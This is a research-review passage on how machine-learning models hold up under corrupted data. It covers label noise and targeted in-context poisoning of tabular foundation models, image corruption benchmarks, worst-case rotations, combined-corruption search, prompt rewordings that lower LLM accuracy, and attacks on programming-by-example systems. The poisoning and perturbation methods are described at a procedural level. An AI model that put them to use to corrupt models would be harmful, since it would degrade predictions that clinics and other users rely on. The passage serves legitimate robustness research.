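Several 2026 papers claim that tabular models are robust to damaged data. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) call TabPFN "remarkably resilient". They added up to 510 irrelevant columns to synthetic tables with two informative ones, and in another test mislabelled up to 35% of the rows at random. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) describe their model as quite robust to label noise compared with tree-based models. They replaced up to 50% of the training labels in six datasets with random ones. In a yes/no task, about half of the replacements would be correct by chance, so at most about 25% of the labels would be wrong. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) finds that TabPFN's lead over classical models grows when 10% or 20% of labels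 are made wrong at random.

Random label errors are a weak test, whatever the model. If each label in a yes/no task is wrong with probability $e$, the recorded share of positives among people with features $x$ is

$$P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid x) = e + (1-2e)\,P(Y=1 \mid x).$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, a group that is mostly positive still looks mostly positive. In the table of 1,000 people, 35% random errors lower the disease rate among those with $X=1$ from 80% to 59% and raise it among the others from 20% to 41%. The right prediction for each group is unchanged, so these 350 wrong labels don't affect accuracy, whereas 150 well-chosen ones reduce it to a coin toss. Random errors make learning harder in small samples, so these models' better performance than decision trees is a real advantage. But the tests don't show how well the models would perform with errors concentrated in one group.

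A high benchmark rank can also lead to a claim of robustness when the model hasn't been tested on corrupted data. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) raised TabPFN-2.5's rating for robustness to noise from 9 to 10 after the model did well on a general benchmark. The paper reasonably assigns only moderate confidence to this change, because an overall rank doesn't measure performance under added noise.

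#### Targeted damage

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) worked out how three models reach their predictions, then designed damage to exploit this. TabPFNv2 and Mitra in effect take a weighted vote among similar context rows, while TabICLv2 compares each new row with the average of each class. "Hub poison" flips the labels of the rows closest to all the others. "Rank warp" replaces each number with its rank in the column, which keeps the order but loses the distances. "SVD burial" changes the relative weight of the directions of high and low variation in the data. The table gives average accuracy on 24 datasets, calculated from the clean scores and the reported losses.

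| Damage | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| Hub poison | 84.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Rank warp | 80.2% | 78.7% | 87.7% |
| SVD burial | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.2% |

All three models face the same damage here, so the comparison is fair, which may not be true of the SAVAGE results. The models are practically tied on clean data. Mitra leads by more than seven points under rank warp, because it already converts values to quantiles, and TabICLv2 leads by about four under SVD burial. Results vary a lot around these averages (the 95% interval for TabICLv2's loss under rank warp runs from 3 to 19 points), but this is the clearest evidence so far that damaging the data can reveal differences between models that score about the same on a benchmark. People designed these patterns using knowledge of the models. A search without that knowledge might have found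 worse patterns, or might never have tried converting values to ranks.

Choosing rows deliberately doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on network traffic records. They filled up to 20% of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows that lay unusually close to the opposite class, and found no systematic loss of accuracy. They took equal numbers of rows from both classes, so the selection didn't bias the context towards either. When they instead relabelled attacks as harmless traffic, TabICL's accuracy was still 0.99 at a 10% corruption budget but fell to 0.88 at 20%, with large differences between runs. TabPFN-2.5 stayed at 0.99. This relabelling targets one class but picks rows within it at random, so it falls between the random tests and a search.

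An overall score can also miss serious harm to individuals. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) copied a row that the model classified correctly and added the copy to the context with the wrong label. On 30 datasets, this flipped the prediction for 53% of such rows with TabICLv2 and 65% with TabPFN-3.5. Three copies flipped almost all of them, while performance on the other rows hardly changed. The context had up to 2,400 rows, so one copy could be as little as 0.04% of it. The weakness isn't new, since a random forest trained on the same data was even easier to mislead, though a logistic regression hardly reacted. Alparslan studies this as an attack, but a clinic could cause the same damage by accident if it registered a patient twice with conflicting diagnoses.

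Researchers have also run automated searches against these models, but only for changes to the new rows, not to the context. Djilani (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, searched for small changes to a row that would alter its prediction. Gradually replacing context rows with these altered rows made the models more robust. Nassiri and colleagues found that optimised changes usually did more harm than random noise of the same size.

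None of these studies searches for a readable rule, like SAVAGE's, that damages the labelled rows and lowers the overall score. Missing values would be an obvious place to start, because TabICLv2 fills them with the column mean, according to Qu and colleagues, and the mean imputer was among the methods that did badly under SAVAGE's patterns on Adult, at least with a logistic regression. The search would also be quick, because these models don't need retraining for each trial. TabICLv2 takes about 0.9 seconds per dataset on a benchmark of 300 datasets, so 1,000 trials on a typical dataset would take about 15 minutes.

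#### Training with quality scores

Another approach is to tell the model which columns to distrust. Sabella, Archetti and colleagues (2026), in *QuAIL*, multiply each column $j$ by an adjustable factor $g_j$ and add a penalty to the training objective,

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \phi(1-q_j)\,(g_j - a_j)^2,$$

where $D$ is the number of columns, $q_j$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, $a_j$ is a reference value that they update from time to time, and $\phi$ is an increasing function. The lower a column's quality, the harder it is for training to change its factor, so the model can't quickly come to rely on unreliable data.

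Sabella and colleagues damaged about 10% of the cells in 50 datasets, only in the training data. The damage was random in one version and depended on the values in the other, where extreme numbers and rare categories went missing more often, larger numbers got more noise, and errors spread from one column to others in the same row. Neither version changed the labels or used them to decide what to damage. QuAIL improved F1 over an ordinary neural network by 1.0% when the damage was random and 1.9% when it depended on the values. For tasks that predict a number, it raised the share of variance explained by 3.0% and 1.3%, respectively. Part of these small gains may come from tuning, since QuAIL's own settings were tuned on top of the ordinary network's eight best configurations.

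The value-dependent damage is a harder test than most of those run on foundation models, but no automated search produced it. A search would exploit the fact that a quality score measures how reliable a column is but not whose values are wrong. In the table of 1,000 people, 300 blanks under $X$ would give the column a score of 0.7 whether they fell at random or only on ill people with $X=1$, even though the random blanks do no harm and the others make the model useless.

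## Evidence from images, text and code

All the searches described so far used tabular data, and only one, on about 900 patients, included a direct comparison with a hand-designed benchmark. Similar comparisons exist for images, text and code. Most of them corrupt a trained model's inputs rather than its training data, so each test takes little compute, but this also changes what a search can find.

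### Which corruptions get onto the list

ImageNet-C, from 2019, applies 15 kinds of damage to photographs, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and pixelation. Each kind has five strengths, and the benchmark applies only one kind at a time. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed it as an average-case test. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a model's error rate $E$ under corruption $c$, summed over the strengths $s$, by that of AlexNet, an older network:

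$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A model's overall score is the mean of its 15 ratios, in percent. ResNet-50 scores 77, but its ratios run from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. A list with more kinds of blur and fewer kinds of weather would have given it a worse score.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions. They expected progress on the benchmark to reflect general robustness because the list is long and varied. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested that expectation in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*.

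Many methods that do well on ImageNet-C use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Developers leave out the benchmark's own corruptions, but a close relative can slip through. Overlaying several shifted copies of a photo, for example, looks much like motion blur. Mintun and colleagues measured such resemblances with a neural network's internal features. If $f(a)$ is the average change that an alteration $a$ makes to those features, the distance between a training method and a corruption is

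$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the method's alterations. The minimum matters because a network can learn from rare examples, so it is enough if a few alterations come close. Across 512 training methods on a set of small images, this distance went along with the error rate for most corruptions (a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15).

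They then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that a model with standard training performed about equally well on both sets.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

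Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, beat ordinary training by 8.8 points on the old list and by 1.1 on the new one. It went from a tie with AugMix to last place among the augmentation methods. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no such pattern, as three did better on the new list and two did slightly worse. Without two of the new list's ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be almost level with ordinary training.

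This evidence avoids the selection problem that affects SAVAGE's scores. Mintun and colleagues chose the new corruptions because they were different, not because they did harm, and fixed the procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods performed. But robustness was overstated for a different reason than in the diabetes comparison. The image methods had in effect trained models for the benchmark, whereas the diabetes rules left out a whole type of pattern. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out some dissimilar corruptions as a test set, as is done with images. Tabular benchmarks could do that too, though a held-out list written by people who overlook the same type of pattern would still omit the worst cases.

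### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) directly compared random damage with damage found by search in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. Because only three numbers defined each change, they could try a grid of 775 settings on every image. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour images (CIFAR-10) and photographs (ImageNet).

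| Rotation and shift | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| One at random | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Worst of ten at random | 73% | 20% | 48% |
| Found by following gradients | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| Worst on the grid | 26% | 3% | 31% |

Harmful rotations are common enough that ten random tries found more than half of the extra harm on CIFAR-10 and about half on ImageNet. Harmful corruption patterns are rare for the Adult data, where the worst of 100 random corruptions left the AUC at 0.85.

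The grid result also answers a different question from a SAVAGE score, because every image gets its own worst rotation. SAVAGE looks for a single rule that does the most damage to the model as a whole. If $a_i(c)$ is 1 when the model classifies image $i$ correctly under damage $c$, and 0 otherwise, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{c}\, a_i(c) \;\le\; \min_{c}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(c).$$

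If one photo fails only when rotated 10 degrees and another only when rotated 20, searching for each photo's worst angle separately gives an accuracy of 0%, but no single angle applied to both lowers it below 50%. The 31% on ImageNet is therefore relevant to people who hold their phones at many different angles, but it overstates the harm from a camera mounted at one crooked angle.

Testing only on random corruptions can also make a fix look more effective than it is. When Engstrom and colleagues trained the ImageNet model on randomly rotated and shifted images, its accuracy under random changes rose from 63% to 69%, but its worst-case accuracy rose only from 31% to 33%. Training instead on the most harmful of ten random changes to each image raised worst-case accuracy to 53%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

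Gradient-based search did slightly less harm than a single random change on CIFAR-10 and barely more on ImageNet, because it gets stuck on the loss's many small peaks. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) reports a similar failure for a system that must handle the roll of an aircraft's camera. A gradient method failed to outperform random search, while a method that divides up the whole range of angles found the worst cases at every limit from 2 to 30 degrees. SAVAGE doesn't use gradients, which is apparently little disadvantage for changes of this kind.

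#### When random tests predict the worst case

Noise added to every pixel behaves differently. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that mistakes under random noise and mistakes under tiny, carefully chosen changes are the same phenomenon. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear model. If random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, the nearest error to the clean image lies at a distance of

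$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is 0.23. But a small colour image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ away from the original. An error therefore exists more than 20 times closer than the noise reaches. The neural networks that Ford and colleagues measured came close to this prediction.

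For pixel noise, even a small failure rate in a random test suggests that the model is vulnerable in the worst case, and improving robustness to one tends to improve robustness to the other. On Adult, the results of random damage didn't indicate the harm that a search could find. The formula describes changes to the inputs of a finished model, so it doesn't cover gaps in the training data that alter what the model learns.

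### Searching over combinations of corruptions

ImageNet-C tests blur and noise separately, but a photo taken at dusk from a moving car may have both. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team than Shades-of-Null, searches over combinations of corruptions. For images, it uses speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each at a level from 0 (none) to 5, which gives $6^4 = 1296$ settings.

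Searching for damage alone would lead straight to level 5 of everything, an image that nobody could recognise. TESTNAV therefore has two goals. For a setting $\theta$, the first is the drop in the task score $\psi$ between the clean test set $D$ and its damaged version $D_\theta$:

$$\delta(\theta) = \max\big(\psi(D) - \psi(D_\theta),\, 0\big)$$

The second goal is the similarity $\rho(\theta)$ between damaged and original inputs. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Suppose light blur lowers accuracy by 10 points at a similarity of 0.9, noise lowers it by 8 points at 0.8, and a mixture lowers it by 20 points at 0.7. Blur dominates noise because it lowers accuracy more and keeps the inputs more similar to the originals. Neither blur nor the mixture dominates the other, so both belong to the Pareto front, the set of settings that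 no other setting dominates.

To find the front without trying everything, TESTNAV uses the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II, which works as follows:

1. Try 110 random settings and record both goals for each.
2. Create new settings by mixing the levels of existing ones and changing some of them at random, then try any that are new.
3. Rank all old and new settings: first those that nothing dominates, then those dominated only by the first group, and so on.
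4. Keep the best 110. Where a group doesn't fit completely, prefer settings with few close neighbours, so that the search covers the whole range from mild to severe damage.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Arif and colleagues also tried all 1,296 settings, so they know the true front. For images, it contains 27 settings whether similarity is measured by SSIM or KID. SSIM compares each damaged image with its original, while KID compares the damaged images as a group with the originals as a group.

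| Corruptions combined | Possible settings | On the front (SSIM) | On the front (KID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 150 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 500 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 625 | 2 | 2 |

Under SSIM, 18 of the 27 best trade-offs combine corruptions, and a benchmark that applies corruptions one at a time would miss all 18. But nine of the 20 single corruptions are among the best trade-offs, compared with 1.4% of the combinations, so someone with time for only 20 tests would do better to run the single corruptions than to pick combinations at random. These counts don't measure how much further the combinations reduce accuracy, so they don't establish how much a one-at-a-time benchmark misleads.

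Text and code gave similar results. When similarity was measured by how many short character sequences two texts share, combinations made up 11 of the 13 settings on the front for recognising paraphrased questions, and 18 of 20 and 23 of 24 for two sets of programming tasks.

#### How good the search is

Because the true front is known, it is possible to check whether the search found all of it, which was mostly impossible in the SAVAGE experiments. TESTNAV had to try between 36% and 89% of all settings to find the whole front, and at the upper end, trying every setting would have taken little more work.

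Arif and colleagues compared TESTNAV with random order, with a greedy search that changes one level at a time, and with a genetic algorithm that merges both goals into one number. They scored each method by the share of the front it had found, averaged over the search. TESTNAV came first in three of eight comparisons, including both image comparisons. The greedy search won three and the genetic algorithm two. TESTNAV's three wins overstate its relative performance, because Arif and colleagues had tuned its settings on the same four datasets and gave the genetic algorithm those settings too. TESTNAV always beat random order, though, scoring 0.65 to 0.73 against about 0.5.

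TESTNAV searches only types and levels of corruption that are fixed in advance, so it can't find a type that people left off the list. The models it tests are also small. The code-generation model has 2 billion parameters and passes 23% of one set of tasks when the prompts are uncorrupted. Large current models may fail on different combinations of corruptions, or on fewer.

### Language models and reworded questions

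*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested larger language models by changing the wording of questions from popular benchmarks without changing the right answers. The changes were of four types: word-level noise, such as typos and split words; padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks; added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrases. To check that the meaning survived, a language model judged samples of every type, and three people also labelled samples of the riskiest types. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the changed question kept all the crucial information.

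The table shows the drop in accuracy under the most harmful change in each group, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

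Each figure is the largest drop across a short hand-made list of corruptions, so it already reveals more than an average would. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably lowered its scores. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy but barely helped against the noise. Its drop on the most harmful word-level changes shrank from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Applying a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This includes cases where only two nearly tied models swapped places. With six models, one such swap gives a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new order. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no worked examples, equivalent to about one or two swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67, about the same as one model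 falling three places, which is a large enough change for someone choosing a model to notice.

Romanou and colleagues also separate hard questions from fragile answers. For each question, take the share $p$ of versions that the model answers correctly. The variance of right and wrong answers then splits into

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)].$$

A question that the model always or never gets right adds nothing to the second part, while one it gets right in eight versions out of ten adds 0.16. The second part was about half the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Because each version ran only once, the second part also includes some randomness in the models' answers.

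Combined changes again did more harm than single ones. In a case study with Qwen3-8B, applying two changes in a row lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, and the result depended on their order. Romanou and colleagues describe the meaning check only for single changes, so some questions changed twice may have become unreadable.

#### Does robustness come with performance?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They ran nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. Every question came in 24 versions, with paraphrases, different worked examples, random strings and other changes. They call a model robust on a question if all 24 answers agree. Across model-dataset pairs, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in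 robustness, and no type of change stood out as the most harmful. They suggest that explicitly measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis, since models will become robust on a task once they master it.

Part of this link is arithmetic, because a model that answers nearly every version correctly must also answer consistently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow for this by comparing the models with chance. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 24 versions right for only 48% of questions ($0.97^{24}$). On the film reviews, the chance figures were between 33% and 54%, while the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. But errors are rarely independent. A model that always misses the same 3% of reviews would easily beat the baseline without being especially robust, simply because some reviews are harder for it than others.

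The correlation is also mostly useful for comparing tasks. Two models from the same family, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differed by one point in performance on a set of yes/no reading questions, but one gave consistent answers to 78% of them and the other to only 56%. A buyer choosing a model for that task would learn little about this difference from the performance scores. GPT-5 also fits the correlation poorly. In Brittlebench, it had high accuracy but lost more of it on average than the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

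The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured the overall effect of each type of change, while Romanou and colleagues measured the worst change for each model. Padding can severely harm the performance of one 8-billion-parameter model and still have a small average effect. Neither team searched for harmful wording, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues state that their result may not extend to strong adversarial attacks. On tables, good performance did not protect the diabetes model, which started from an F1 of 0.95.

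### Random and strategic errors in code

Damage to the data a system learns from is closer to the diabetes case. In programming by example, a user gives a few inputs with the desired outputs, and the software finds a program that fits them. Spreadsheets use this to fill in columns. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) compares random mistakes in such examples with the most harmful ones. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Si and Zhang consider a deliberate attacker.

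Suppose the examples are "Ada Lovelace" → "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" → "Grace". The obvious program returns the first word. If someone changes the second output to "Hopper", the first-word and second-word programs each fit one example, so the software may pick the wrong one. If the second output is instead a typo such as "Grave", the first-word program still fits one example and the second-word program fits neither.

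How many changes it takes depends on the margin $m$, the number of examples on which the right program and its rival disagree. After $k$ of those outputs change to suit the rival, the right program has $k$ errors and the rival has $m-k$. The rival at least draws level once

$$k \ge \frac{m}{2}.$$

In 30 constructed tasks with a margin of one, a single chosen change always broke the program. Random typos never did, and random changes about as large as the chosen ones broke it in 6.5% of trials. With a margin of two or three, no single change broke the program. On a public set of text-processing tasks with three examples each, one change broke 1 of 79 tasks and two changes broke all 79. With five examples each, two changes broke none of the 66 tasks and three broke them all. The results for the invented table of 1,000 people shifted in a similarly abrupt way.

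Narrow beam search failed here too when the damage required two coordinated changes. A search that kept only the best first change never found the damage, while one that kept the best 32 partial solutions found it every time.

On an independent collection of 325 tasks, the gap was much smaller. The software could handle 141 of the tasks, and the search broke eight of these (5.7%). Random typos, tried five times per task, succeeded in seven of 705 trials (1.0%). If those seven successes fell on seven different tasks, the worst of five typos would have broken seven tasks, one fewer than the search. Si and Zhang compare the search with the success rate of single random trials, which gives the search more tries per task. The constructed tasks don't have this problem, because random typos failed there in all 200 trials per task.

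Si and Zhang also tested language models on 20 of the margin-one tasks. With one example changed, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all fell from 100% correct to 0%. This is weak evidence about the quality of the models, because the changed examples in a margin-one task fit the rival program perfectly, and a careful person who saw only those examples would give the same "wrong" answers. The only defence is more examples, or a warning that the examples are ambiguous. A badly damaged table can likewise support a false conclusion so well that no cleaning method could recover the truth from it.

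### Bad advice in a search for models

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, studied errors in advice rather than in data. Automated model search tries different combinations of model and data preparation and keeps the best. In some recent systems, a language model, called a critic, reviews the results so far and recommends what to try next. Du and colleagues gave such a system eight rounds to choose from 96 combinations. With an 8-billion-parameter critic, it chose a worse model than random choice did on seven of eight datasets. The loss was typically about 0.03 AUC, but on the Adult dataset, AUC was 0.68 with the critic and 0.93 without it.

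To find out which errors do the harm, they started from a good search policy and replaced a growing share of its choices. Random replacements cost less than 0.005 AUC even when they took over every round. Deliberately bad replacements also did little at first, then caused clear losses once they made up between 60% and 90% of the rounds on most datasets. The explanation lies in keeping the best result. A bad suggestion can't make the current best any worse, so it only wastes a round. If a search of $T$ rounds needs $T_0$ good ones, it can afford to waste a share of about

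$$1 - \frac{T_0}{T}.$$

With eight rounds and one to three good ones needed, that is between 63% and 88%.

The finding about random errors is less striking than it looks, because such errors could do little harm on these datasets. When random choices take over every round, the system becomes random search, which the good policy beat by no more than 0.005 AUC. Random errors would do more harm in a harder search, where good combinations are rare. The harm from misleading advice also depends on the setting. With 250 combinations and 20 rounds, the loss that the same critic caused on Adult disappeared.

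The rest of the argument does apply to tables, with one difference. Errors in no consistent direction tend to cancel out or waste a little effort, while errors in the same direction add up. But a model search keeps a record of its best result, which protects what it has already found. A model trained on a damaged table has no such record, because every wrong or missing value affects the same fit.

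### How each field decides what is realistic

In every direct comparison across images, text and code, worst-case corruptions harmed models more than random ones. Results also depended on which corruptions were tested. Both findings hold for tabular data, but the size of the gap between worst-case and random corruptions doesn't carry over, because it depends on how rare the harmful cases are and whether the search can choose a different corruption for each input.

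Realism is the biggest difference. Anyone can look at a rotated photo and confirm that it still shows a dog, or read a question with typos and confirm that the answer is the same. TESTNAV can therefore automate the check with a similarity score, and Brittlebench can use a language model as judge. However, similarity doesn't measure how likely an input is. A photo taken in thick fog is common but looks nothing like the clear original, while a photo with a faint pattern of altered pixels looks identical to the original but would never occur by accident. The results also depend on which similarity measure is used. Under both SSIM and KID, 27 settings deserve attention, but nine of them are single corruptions under SSIM and only four under KID.

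A damaged training table can't be checked this way. One record with a blank looks like any other, and the harm comes from which people's records have blanks. The natural similarity score for tables would be the share of cells left intact, which is nearly the same measure as the error budget. By that score, the searched diabetes rule would probably count as more realistic than the hand-designed ones, because it seems to have blanked far fewer values. Whether its pattern of blanks could occur in practice depends on the clinic's forms and procedures, which the table doesn't record.

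TESTNAV's two goals could still be useful for tables if an expert's rating of plausibility replaced the similarity score. But TESTNAV tried at least 464 settings to find a complete front, and few experts would agree to rate that many rules. Instead, the program could search at several error budgets and collect the few dozen most harmful rules, and the expert would rate only those.
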